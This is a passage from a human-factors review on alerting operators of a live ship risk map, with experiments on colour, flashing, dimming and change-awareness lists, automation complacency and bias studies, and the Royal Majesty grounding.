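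An officer can't make up for this by keeping track of every dot. In multiple-object tracking experiments, a few of a set of identical shapes blink, all the shapes then move about for some seconds, and the observer has to say which blinked. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced the method in 1988 and found that people could follow up to about five shapes among ten, with more errors as the number rose. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri showed in 2007 that the limit depends on speed: people could follow up to eight slow shapes but only one very fast one. Ships cross a map slowly, which helps, but the observers in these experiments tracked the shapes for only seconds and had nothing else to do, whereas an officer has a radio to answer and a shift of several hours.

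### Colour against flashing

In August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The controller said he had not seen the small aircraft on his radar display. *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1990), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, tested whether colour or flashing would make such an unexpected aircraft easier to notice.

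Sixty-four students each spent two hours at a simulated radar console. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the main task was to spot conflicts, meaning any two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. Eight times during the session, a small triangle representing an unidentified aircraft appeared among stationary green dots about the same size. It disappeared after 90 seconds if the student hadn't reported it. Each student saw only one kind of triangle. Half the students worked under a high load, in which an alarm sounded if they took longer than 26 seconds to find a conflict, and repeated alarms reduced a cash bonus. The other students had 90 seconds to find each conflict.

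| Triangle | Mean time to notice | Missed under high load | Missed under low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green, steady** | 17.96 s | 9 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| **Red, steady** | 10.37 s | 3 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| **Green, flashing** | 5.29 s | 0 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| **Red, flashing** | 3.20 s | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The mean times count each missed triangle as 90 seconds, which exaggerates the differences a little. Flashing cut the time by 71% compared with shape alone, or by 61% if the misses are left out. Colour cut it by 42%, which was only just statistically significant.

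The steady red triangle is the relevant case for a risk map. It was the only red object on a green display, so it should have popped out, yet students took ten seconds on average to report it. Video recordings showed that during every miss, in any condition, the student's eyes were open and scanning the screen. The students were busy comparing altitudes, whereas people in pop-out experiments are asked to look for the odd item.

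Difficult conditions also affected the detection of flashing triangles less. Students took longer to find steady triangles near the corners of the screen than near the middle, and longer under high load than under low load. Neither position nor load significantly affected how quickly they found flashing triangles. Detection slowed in the second hour, but less for flashing triangles than for steady ones. Thackray and Touchstone still warned that flashing distracts, and recommended that it stop as soon as the controller touches the target to acknowledge it.

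New objects are especially good at attracting attention. The red triangles were new objects when they appeared, so a dot that is already on the risk map and turns red may attract attention less well than they did.

### Why a blinking alert can still fail

Imbert and colleagues tested two alerts that controllers had used since 1999 and three newer designs. The blinking alert did badly. The 30 participants, mostly engineers but including five controllers, worked for the French civil aviation research centre. Each steered an aircraft along a winding route by entering flight levels and headings, and had to click on any other aircraft that showed an alert. Alerts always appeared more than 15 degrees from the aircraft being steered. Each participant received 40 alerts, eight of each design, and had about 20 seconds to respond to each.

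| Design | What the participant saw | Missed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| **Static colour** | An orange-red word in the aircraft's label | 20 |
| **Blinking colour** | A coloured word, on for 0.8 s and off for 0.2 s | 21 |
| **Moving box** | Four yellow chevrons pulsing outwards from the label once a second | 0 |
| **Halo** | Circles closing in from the steered aircraft to the one with the alert | 0 |
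| **Darkened screen** | All other aircraft fading while the one with the alert vibrated | 0 |

Participants took more than twice as long to respond to the coloured words as to the other designs, a difference of about three seconds. The blinking word is the controllers' urgent alert and the static word is the ordinary warning, but Imbert and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two attracted attention.

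The halo and the darkened screen got the fastest responses, but participants steered less accurately with them than with the moving box. Several participants said that the darkened screen forced them to drop a task that might matter more than the alert, and that the task was then hard to resume. Imbert and colleagues preferred the box because it caused neither problem.

The two studies used very different flashes, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that flashing works. Thackray and Touchstone's whole triangle flashed four times a second, while in the French study one word in a label vanished for a fifth of a second, once a second. The chevrons moved over a much larger area and with a jerk. Someone looking 20 degrees away can easily miss a brief gap in a small word. A designer who is told that "the dots flash" should therefore ask how much of the dot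 flashes and how fast.

Imbert and colleagues concluded that colour, even when animated, is less effective than movement. The experiment supports this only loosely, because the moving box also differed from the blinking word in colour and size. The other aircraft stood still, so little competed with a moving alert for attention. Participants were also told to prioritise alerts over steering, which probably reduced the number of misses.

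### Reaching an operator who is absorbed in something else

Professional controllers missed far more alerts in a harder test. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) studied attentional tunnelling, in which people become so absorbed in one task that they miss unexpected events elsewhere. Twenty-two controllers with an average of 15 years' experience guided arriving aircraft towards a runway in two demanding 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario included six conflict alerts, which used the same kind of blinking word. The controllers noticed only 57.9% of them, compared with 91% of the blinking alerts in the 2014 experiment, where participants had only one aircraft to steer.

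In the other scenario, an orange-red flash also covered the entire screen for 0.3 seconds whenever an alert began. It was faint enough that every label stayed readable. Detection rose to 69.4%, a gain of about two-thirds of an alert out of six, and the average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. The researchers found no significant harm to the main task, unlike with the darkened screen.

Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant. Half of them worked it out, while the rest thought that the software or the screen was faulty, or that the researchers were trying to stress them. Those who understood the flash noticed 91.7% of the alerts that used it, compared with 47.0% for those who didn't. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that training is necessary, which seems right, but training may not bring everyone up to 91.7%. The controllers who understood the flash also responded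 faster whether or not it was there, so they may simply have been coping better with the task.

A full-screen flash alerts an operator to a problem without showing where it is. It would also quickly lose its effect if every flagged dot triggered it. The 1,000-vessel map with the lenient threshold produces about 58 flags in an eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. Saint-Lot and colleagues used six flashes in 15 minutes and did not test how operators respond after weeks of flashes.

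### Changes that happen while nobody is looking

All these alerts depend on somebody watching the screen. An officer who looks down at the log while a ship turns towards the shore misses the turn, and afterwards sees only the ship's current course. Failing to notice a visible change because attention was elsewhere is called change blindness, and it is severe even on simple displays. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, asked people to pick out the object that had changed on a naval combat display with only eight objects. People needed two or more selections on nearly a third of trials. On 15% of trials, they picked three wrong objects and then did no better than chance.

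*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) explains why changes are hard to notice when objects move and look alike. To find out what changed during a two-minute phone call, an officer has to remember where each ship was, match each remembered ship to a dot on the current map, and compare their courses. People remember far less of a scene than they think, so the officer often has nothing to compare with. Even with a good memory of where three fishing boats were, the officer may not be able to tell which is which after they have changed places.

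People miss many more changes when there are more aircraft and the task is realistic. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe their 2003 experiment, in which undergraduates watched either 13 or 40 aircraft around a warship and reported the most threatening changes. Sometimes they had to leave the display for a minute of mental arithmetic. With tools comparable to those in a Navy combat centre, they correctly identified only 34% of critical changes. (The 2006 paper gives an error rate of 60%, which would mean 40% correct.) Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. If a port asks its officers whether they would notice a ship changing course, their answers will probably be too optimistic.

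Interruptions account for only part of the problem. In a second experiment in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), members of the public watched about 50 aircraft. People using the ordinary map missed 48% of the changes that occurred while the screen was blank and 30% of those that occurred while it was visible. The aircraft moved at realistic speeds, so even the fastest took nearly half a minute to cross one degree of the visual field, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. A ship turning on a map of the whole harbour also hardly seems to move, so its movement does not attract attention the way a jumping chevron does.

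### Why a list did better than circles or a replay

If people can't detect changes themselves, software can detect them, but the designer has to decide how to present them. Smallman and St. John compared four displays in their 2003 experiment. The first was the ordinary map. The second added a table beside the map that listed each change and its time, and the third had both the table and red circles around the changed aircraft. In the fourth, called CHEX (for "Change History Explicit"), participants could sort the table, and selecting an entry highlighted that aircraft on the map.

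The plain table improved performance, and the red circles did not improve it further. The linked table did best. On the crowded display, people were 80% faster with it than with the ordinary map and 40% faster than with the circles.

The 2005 experiment helps explain this. Its 35 participants each used one of five tools during three 15-minute scenarios, which contained about 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes. One group had only the map. A second could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, and a third had a replay in which red triangles marked the aircraft that had changed. A fourth group had the triangles on the live map, where they stayed until the participant reported the change. The fifth had the linked table.

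With the linked table, nobody missed a change. People took about one second to report a change that happened in front of them and about ten seconds to report one that happened during an interruption. With the map alone, they took 17 and 23 seconds. The triangles on the live map also kept misses low, but they led to more wrong reports than any other tool. A triangle showed that an aircraft had changed without showing whether it had sped up, turned or descended, so people guessed.

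Red circles have the same weakness. An officer who comes back from a phone call to find eight circled ships cannot tell which change is the most serious or which came first. A list that reads "14:06, tanker, turned towards shore" shows both, and the link to the map saves the officer from searching for the tanker.

The replay took 22 seconds for changes people could have seen live and 32 seconds for those they had missed, which was slower than having no tool. People watching a replay still have to spot the change, but at high speed, and they aren't watching the live map meanwhile. Participants didn't notice that the replay wasn't helping them. They used the plain replay 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third. Frequent use of a feature is therefore poor evidence that it helps operators.

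The linked table recorded every change that mattered, which few real systems would do, so participants could almost copy the answers from it. The experiment shows that a list is a good way to pass on what software has found, but it doesn't show how well people would do if the software missed a turning tanker or filled the table with unimportant changes, such as those in a yacht race. Choosing which changes to list involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting a colour threshold.

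Busy people may also ignore a list. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports two experiments on how people used such a table. In the first, participants made 12.5% of their aircraft selections through the table and spent 2.4% of their viewing time on it. In the second, where detecting changes was their only task, these shares rose to 45.5% and 11.5%. Individuals varied widely, which suggests that some relied heavily on the table and others hardly used it.

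The best place for the information may depend on what the operator is doing. In a different task, supervising a mission, St. John and Smallman found that people did better when new messages appeared on the map and older ones appeared only on request. They suggest that people returning from an interruption can tolerate more clutter, since catching up is their main job at that point. A port's map could mark all the new changes for an officer who returns to the desk, then move them to the list once the officer has looked at them.

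### Dimming the dots that seem safe

Circles, flashes and triangles all add something to a crowded screen. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, instead made the harmless aircraft fainter. Their study is one of the closest to a live risk map, because an algorithm continuously rated how threatening each moving object was, and the rating changed how the object looked.

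In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, 27 experienced US Navy users watched a cluttered airspace and took defensive action against aircraft that posed a significant threat. The algorithm assessed each aircraft with relatively simple rules and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. According to Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation*, the experiment compared two dimmed displays with a standard one, and a medium cut-off for dimming with a high one.

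Dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25% timelier than on the standard display, with an especially large gain for threats away from the centre. St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, also report that people paid more attention to the threats. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the participants considered threatening, because they distrusted the algorithm's assessments and spot-checked the aircraft. Of the 27 participants, 25 preferred the dimmed display. The replay study gives reason not to rely much on preferences, but here people also performed better.

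A port would want both speed and continued checking from its map. One likely reason dimming produced both is that it restores the conditions for pop-out. When most symbols are faint, the few bright ones stand out again. Differences in brightness also remain visible in parts of the visual field where colours are hard to tell apart, which would fit the larger gain for threats far from the centre.

The dimmed aircraft also stayed on the map, so a user who doubted the algorithm could still find one and check it. The rules were simple enough that an experienced user could probably guess where they would go wrong. And these users knew how to assess an aircraft without help, so they could check the algorithm against their own judgement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared dimming with no dimming rather than, say, simple rules with complicated ones or experts with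 novices.

Imbert and colleagues' darkened screen also dimmed everything but the important aircraft, but it disrupted people's work. It darkened suddenly for a single alert, whereas the Navy display adjusted each symbol according to its threat and left all the more threatening ones bright. This suggests that dimming works better as a permanent feature of the map than as an alarm.

The algorithm could dim a real threat. If a port used the lenient threshold and dimmed every green dot on the 1,000-vessel map, about 942 vessels would fade, including on average one dangerous one. A port can reduce this risk by dimming only the dots with very low scores, but the screen will be busier. This kind of simulation cannot show whether officers would keep spot-checking the faint dots after months in which they turned out to be harmless, because that depends on trust.

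### Choosing how to draw a change

Each method has a different weakness, so a designer can use one to cover for another.

| Method | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour** | Shows the level of risk all the time and hardly disrupts other work | People miss changes away from their gaze, or when many dots share the colour |
| **Flashing or a moving box** | Attracts attention even at the edge of the screen | Distracts until somebody acknowledges it, and several at once compete |
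| **Dimming** | Makes risky dots stand out without adding marks to the map | Makes a wrongly dimmed dot harder to notice |
| **List linked to the map** | Keeps a record of what changed and when | Draws the eyes away from the map, and busy operators may not use it |
| **Full-screen flash** | Can reach an operator who is absorbed in another task | Does not show where the problem is, and may lose its effect with frequent use |

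The tanker that will reach the rocks in three hours can turn red, pulse until the officer clicks on it, and go on the list. The ferry that may hit a yacht in two minutes justifies a full-screen flash, followed at once by a moving box around its dot, because the officer has no time to search. If the flash were used for both, officers would learn that they can wait before responding to it. None of these experiments tested this combination, so a port should try it on officers who are also handling the radio and the log. Almost any design would look good if they only had to watch the map.

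Colour-blind operators need particular care because they are most likely to confuse red and green, the usual risk colours. Among people of northern European descent, about one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred has some difficulty telling red from green. A team of twelve men therefore has an over 60% chance of including at least one who is affected, unless the employer screens for it. Red also looks darker to some colour-blind people than to people with normal colour vision, so the most dangerous dots could be the hardest to see on a black background.

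Thackray and Touchstone's results for colour don't apply to operators with colour-deficient vision, because all 64 students had normal colour vision. The red triangles were also about a third brighter than the green ones, so brightness may have contributed to the benefit of colour. A designer can make the map usable for these operators by changing another feature along with the hue, such as the dot's shape, size or brightness, or by printing the risk score next to the dot. Viewing the map in greyscale is a quick way to check whether the flagged dots still stand out. Flashing doesn't depend on colour vision, and in the FAA experiment it worked nearly as well without colour as with it. Students noticed the flashing green triangles only about two seconds later than the flashing red ones.

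## Watching the map and missing what the system did not flag

Boxes, flashes and lists help only with dangers that the software has detected. On the 1,000-vessel map with the lenient threshold, an average of one dangerous vessel per shift stays green, and the operator can find it only by checking green dots without a prompt. Since the late 1980s, researchers have measured how often people catch failures of this kind. Their results differ widely, partly because only some participants had other work to do at the same time.

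### Where an operator looks

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model around 2001 to predict where pilots look. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something stands out, and effort is the work of looking at it, such as a long eye movement or a turn of the head. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that there will be something new to see. Value is how much that information matters for the task. In its simplest form, the model is

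P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

where P(A) stands for the chance that the person looks at area A, the capital letters are the four ratings, and the small letters are weights that show how much each rating counts. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. The sum is a score, so to get a percentage one divides it by the total for all the areas that compete for attention.

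Suppose an officer could look at either a red dot in the middle of the map or the drifting tanker, whose dot is still green and near the edge. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 3, and all the weights are 1.

| | Red dot | Green tanker |
|---|---|---|
| **Salience** | 3 | 1 |
| **Effort** | 1 | 2 |
| **Expectancy** | 2 | 1 |
| **Value** | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | 3 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 − 2 + 1 + 3 = 3 |
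| **Share of looks** | 70% | 30% |

The red dot and the tanker have the same value because a grounding would be as serious as whatever the red dot might be doing. An ideal observer would consider only expectancy and value, which would give the red dot 5 points and the tanker 4, or 56% and 44% of the looks. The officer already expects more from the red dot because of its colour, so adding salience counts the colour twice and gives the red dot more attention than the evidence justifies.

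The ratings also change with experience. If the officer opens green dots for a month and finds nothing, the tanker's expectancy rating may fall from 1 to 0. That would lower the tanker's score to 2 and its share of the looks to 22%, although it is in just as much danger.

The SEEV model has predicted pilots' attention well in cockpit studies. Wickens, Sebok and Bzost found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747. They also tested an extended version, N-SEEV, which predicts whether people notice an event. Its predictions of noticing time and accuracy had correlations above 0.95 with the results across the conditions of a simpler cockpit experiment. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a human operator.

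These correlations show that the model can rank instruments and conditions, which is easier than predicting whether one person will miss one event. A cockpit also has a limited number of instruments in fixed places, while a risk map has hundreds of moving dots. A port could use SEEV to compare two layouts, but it would have to measure its own officers' eye movements to get reliable percentages.

### When marking some targets hides others

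SEEV implies that making one object more salient takes attention from the rest. Michelle Yeh, Wickens and colleagues tested this in the late 1990s with displays that soldiers might wear on a helmet. Participants searched a simulated landscape for hidden military targets, and the display pointed to some of them. The landscape occasionally contained a nuclear device. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, but they had little reason to expect one at any given moment.

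The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but they also drew attention away from the nuclear device. In SEEV's terms, the device's high value did not make up for its low expectancy and the pull of the cue. A port can't assume officers will find an unflagged tanker just because they know how bad a grounding would be.

Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, also found that cueing an object made people more likely to miss an unexpected target that appeared with it. The effect was smaller when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because people looked around more when they could not fully trust the cues.

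Later experiments suggest that cues are more likely to make people miss an unmarked danger when that danger is rarer. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, had people play a video game in which they watched a scene and clicked on threats. Cues marked some of the common threats but never a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and people with cues tended to miss it more often, but the difference was not reliable. In the second, it appeared only once, and people with cues missed it more often than people without them.

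The second experiment also included uninformative cues, and these increased misses too. When Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality, the informative cues again hurt performance, but results with the uninformative ones were closer to those with no cues. A marker can therefore do harm by directing attention elsewhere or by cluttering the scene, though the evidence that clutter does harm is weaker.

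Conspicuous objects can also make people stop looking too soon. In laboratory searches where the target is sometimes absent, a bright but irrelevant object leads people to decide sooner that there is no target, and they miss more of the targets that are present. Similarly, an officer who opens a red dot and finds a harmless fishing boat may feel that they have checked that part of the map, even though a drifting tanker is a few centimetres away on the screen.

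### Failures behind a green light

Cueing experiments are usually too short to show how people respond to a system once they are used to it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied this with 24 adults and a simplified flight simulation. Participants kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for them. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off the centre of its scale.

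Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage complacency, because people may stop questioning a system that behaves the same way each time.

The groups with constant and variable reliability did about equally well in the first block, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the software's failures in each of the next 11. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a journal paper on an experiment with this design, reports that people caught an average of 82% of failures with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. People who had only the gauges to watch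 caught nearly all the failures, so the gauges were easy to read and the problem arose when people had to divide their attention.

The participants knew that the software could fail and that they were responsible for catching its failures. But the researchers had also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, much as a port might tell an officer to watch the map while answering the radio. The software was off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group, which suggests that people need time to resume a proper scan after they realise the system has failed.

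These results do not mean that a port should deliberately vary its map's reliability. By the journal's percentages, software with a constant reliability of 87.5% would catch 14 of 16 faults and the person using it would catch a third of the other two, for a total of about 92%. With variable reliability, they would together catch about 95%. Most of that small advantage would disappear if the software were more accurate, because a map that flags 99% of dangerous vessels leaves few for even an inattentive officer to miss.

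The experiment probably made failures easier to catch than on a real map. Even the better software failed twice every ten minutes, whereas an officer may go for weeks without seeing a green dot that is actually dangerous. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested rarer failures by letting the software fail only once. About half the participants caught the failure when they had several tasks to do.

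*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experiments have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### An experiment that found almost no effect

An earlier study used a task more like a risk map and found little sign of complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave 40 students a two-hour radar task much like the one in their later study of flashing triangles, but without the triangles. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft in conflict but missed two pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

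The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each of the 20 students), and those without it caught 36 of 40. When the aid did announce a pair, students took an average of 6.6 seconds to find and acknowledge it, while those without the aid took 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second.

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make people worse at catching its failures. They suggested that the students stayed alert because the instructions said that backing up the computer was an important part of their job. The instructions may have helped, but Parasuraman and colleagues also told people to supervise the software and still found large effects. More likely, the students stayed alert because they had no competing tasks, only the radar display to watch. In the later experiments, people who had only gauges to watch also did nearly perfectly.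 Thackray and Touchstone's study could also have missed a moderate difference, because it had 20 students per group and two failures per student.

The aid did slow people down on its first failure. Students who had it took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the missed pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for those working alone. Some took far longer than the rest. On the second failure the gap shrank to 2.1 seconds (26.0 versus 23.9), mainly because the students without the aid had become slower. An extra 14 seconds would matter if a ferry were about to hit a yacht, but hardly at all if a tanker were three hours from the rocks.

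### Controllers who looked less at the radar

The evidence closest to a live risk map comes from a study of experienced air traffic controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave them a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The study simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes and controllers mostly monitor. When the tool worked, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload.

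In a second experiment, the tool failed to point out one conflict, and more controllers missed it than when they worked without the tool. Eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked less at the radar. This is stronger evidence of complacency than the misses alone, because it shows a change in how people searched. We can't estimate from this experiment how often controllers would miss conflicts at work, because it depended on a single failure that the researchers had arranged.

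Swedish researchers Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) examined the same problem in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, after aircraft came too close to each other in 2011 and 2012. They report that these incidents happened even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers face a trade-off, because examining the tool's warnings leaves less time to search the traffic.

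In a follow-up, *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015) examined how controllers divide their time. They tracked the eyes of 12 controllers with 9 to 38 years' experience during their regular simulator checks. The tool listed conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and could also put red dots on the aircraft involved. Some warnings were false, for instance because the tool had not accounted for one aircraft flying more slowly than the other.

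The controllers used different strategies. One looked at the list of conflicts and then examined the aircraft on it, so what got checked depended on the software. Another mostly followed his own scan, with the red dots switched off, and used the list less. While he was examining a conflict between two aircraft, the display showed that one of them was also in conflict with a third, but he kept looking at the first pair. Lundberg and colleagues analysed only eight such episodes, so they can show that both strategies exist but not which is safer.

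If each of the 58 flagged dots on the example map takes a minute to check, the officer spends almost an hour of an eight-hour shift on them. That leaves enough time to scan the rest of the map, unless the flags arrive in bursts or the radio takes up most of the remaining time.

A live risk map shows risk as colours on the map itself, so operators may not have to look away to a separate list of conflicts. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) argued for this kind of design in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*. They expected controllers to detect conflicts better if the automated information appeared on the main radar display, because communicating with aircraft by text could draw their eyes away from that display.

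However, people don't always use the information in front of them. Duley and colleagues (1997) repeated the gauge experiment with the gauges laid over the joystick task in the middle of the screen. Participants could hardly avoid looking toward them, yet they still did poorly at catching the software's failures. Eye tracking can therefore make an officer seem more careful than he is. His eyes may pass over the tanker every few seconds even if he never compares its course with the shoreline.

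### What people miss when the software is silent

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. In their joystick-and-gauges experiment, the students knew that only the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events.

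The 3% figure shows that the events were easy to see, even while using the joystick. The most likely explanation is that the students with the aid checked the gauges less or paid less attention to what they saw. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. These percentages come from a short laboratory study and are not estimates of what would happen in a control room.

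Professionals show a similar effect when they read medical images. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) compared two groups of experienced readers of breast X-rays, one with software that marks possible cancers and one without. Among the cancer cases that the software left completely unmarked, readers without the software detected 46% and readers with it detected 21%.

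These cancers were much harder to find than the events in Skitka's experiment, so inattention may not be the whole explanation. A reader might have seen a suspicious patch, been unsure about it, and taken the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless. If the system is good, this is reasonable up to a point. On the example map, a vessel's chance of being dangerous falls from 1% to 0.1% once the officer knows that its dot is green. But a reader who sees something suspicious also has their own evidence, and the missing mark should not automatically outweigh it.

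Alberdi and colleagues deliberately used many cases that the software had got wrong. Such cases are rarer in ordinary screening, so the total harm would be smaller, and any benefit from correct marks would offset it. The example map shows only one dangerous vessel per shift as green, so if port officers showed the same drop from 46% to 21%, they would miss one more such vessel every four shifts. But the map also flags nine dangerous vessels per shift, some of which an unaided officer would have overlooked, so it can be well worth having even though it makes officers worse at finding the vessels it misses.

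### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course and with about 1,500 people on board. Nobody was injured. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the watch officers' over-reliance on the bridge's automated features among its probable causes.

The ship had left Bermuda for Boston the day before. Within about an hour of leaving, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It gave a brief alarm and showed the letters "DR" in small type. The autopilot kept using the estimated position, and the display showed the ship on its planned route while it drifted further off course.

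A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was giving correct positions, but the officers plotted the ship's position from GPS every hour without comparing the two. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position disagreed with the autopilot's estimate, but the GPS and the autopilot were both using dead reckoning by then, so their positions agreed.

The officers also misread what they saw outside. The chief officer found a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and place and wrongly assumed it was the one on the route. The next officer on watch could not find the following buoy but told the captain he had seen it. When lookouts later reported lights and pale water, signs of the coast and the shoals, the same officer did not change course.

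The grounding is a real example of an omission error, because for 34 hours the display gave no obvious sign that anything was wrong. The error lasted through several changes of watch, which shows that changing officers helps little if they all rely on the same source. A port map has the same weakness if its risk score, its alarms and the data box behind each dot all use the ship's AIS broadcast, because they will match even when the broadcast is wrong.

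### Is rare checking a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. An operator can look at only one thing at a time, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some events. If a system hardly ever fails, the best schedule includes very few checks of it. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often the operator should have looked, and then show that the operator looked less often.

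The example map supports their argument. An officer who opened all 942 green dots at a minute each would spend nearly 16 hours looking for one dangerous vessel while neglecting the red dots. Leaving most of the green dots unopened is the right decision, and an officer who misses the tanker because it is one of them has been unlucky.

An optimal schedule of checks would not explain some results. A rational monitor should check unreliable software more often than reliable software. In the 1992 experiment, software with a constant reliability of 56.25% failed more than three times as often as software with a constant reliability of 87.5%, but the people using it did not catch a significantly larger share of failures. This suggests that they were not adjusting their checks to the risk. The evidence is limited because only about six people were tested at each level, and nobody calculated the best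 schedule.

Operators also need to check a system to learn how reliable it is. An officer who never opens a green dot will hear about a miss only if it causes an accident or someone outside reports it. If the map then becomes less accurate, perhaps because smugglers have changed their methods, the officer's confidence in it may keep growing.

An officer with limited time can still choose which green dots to check. In the example, about 108 of them have scores from 1 to 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless average, just below the lenient threshold. On average, this group contains 73% of the dangerous vessels that the map leaves green, and opening all of them would take under two hours. Opening 160 green dots at random would give only a 17% chance of finding the dangerous vessel. Checking the highest-scoring green dots would work less well for the drifting tanker, whose score might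 be very low. To catch such errors, the officer has to look for things the algorithm doesn't use, such as which ships are pointing at the shore.

### Is "complacency" only a label?

A more radical criticism is that complacency explains nothing. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that the term is a "folk model", an everyday idea that sounds scientific. They objected that researchers explain it by substituting other vague terms, such as overconfidence, and then apply it far beyond the situations they have studied. They also said the idea is impossible to disprove. If a crew misses a warning, an investigator can always call them complacent.

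Saying that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers ran aground because they were complacent adds nothing to the fact that they missed the error. It may also stop an investigation before anyone asks why the letters "DR" were so small or why the alarm compared two positions that could fail together. Saying that the officers plotted GPS positions every hour and did not compare them with Loran-C is more informative, because it describes behaviour that other people can verify and suggests what to change.

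In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, who had criticised the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload, trust in automation and complacency. Their reply mainly defended the first three. They argued that researchers can measure such concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, separately from task performance. They also cited many experiments in which the concepts had led to falsifiable predictions.

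This reply works for complacency when researchers measure operators' checking directly. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than the others, but they could have found no difference. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students would miss more failures with an aid, and their results contradicted the prediction. Because complacency can fail tests like these, it is more than a label. The criticism is stronger against studies that count only missed failures, and against accident reports that infer complacency from the outcome.

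Moray and Inagaki's objection also still applies, because looking less often is a fault only if the person needed to look more. A port that wants to know whether its officers are complacent should therefore decide in advance which green dots need checking and how often, then compare this with the log of the dots the officers opened. It can do this on an ordinary shift, without waiting for an accident.

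## Checking a flagged dot before acting on it

Most red dots on the 1,000-vessel map are false alarms at either threshold, so the officer has to check a red dot before sending a boat to it. Experiments with pilots, students and doctors show that people often skip such checks or do only part of them. Some open every reading they need and still follow advice that the readings contradict.

### What a proper check consists of

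Researchers must decide which readings a person needed before they can judge whether that person checked a warning properly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. For each fault, they listed all the readings that could help test a diagnosis, then picked out the essential ones. The simplest faults needed two readings, and harder ones needed three or four. The hardest faults looked alike on the readings alone, so the operator also had to change something in the system and watch how it responded.

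A port could make a similar list for each reason its map gives for a flag. It might begin like this:

| Reason for the flag | What to read | What would count against the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Position jumped** | Distance, time between reports, declared speed | The ship could have covered the distance at its normal speed |
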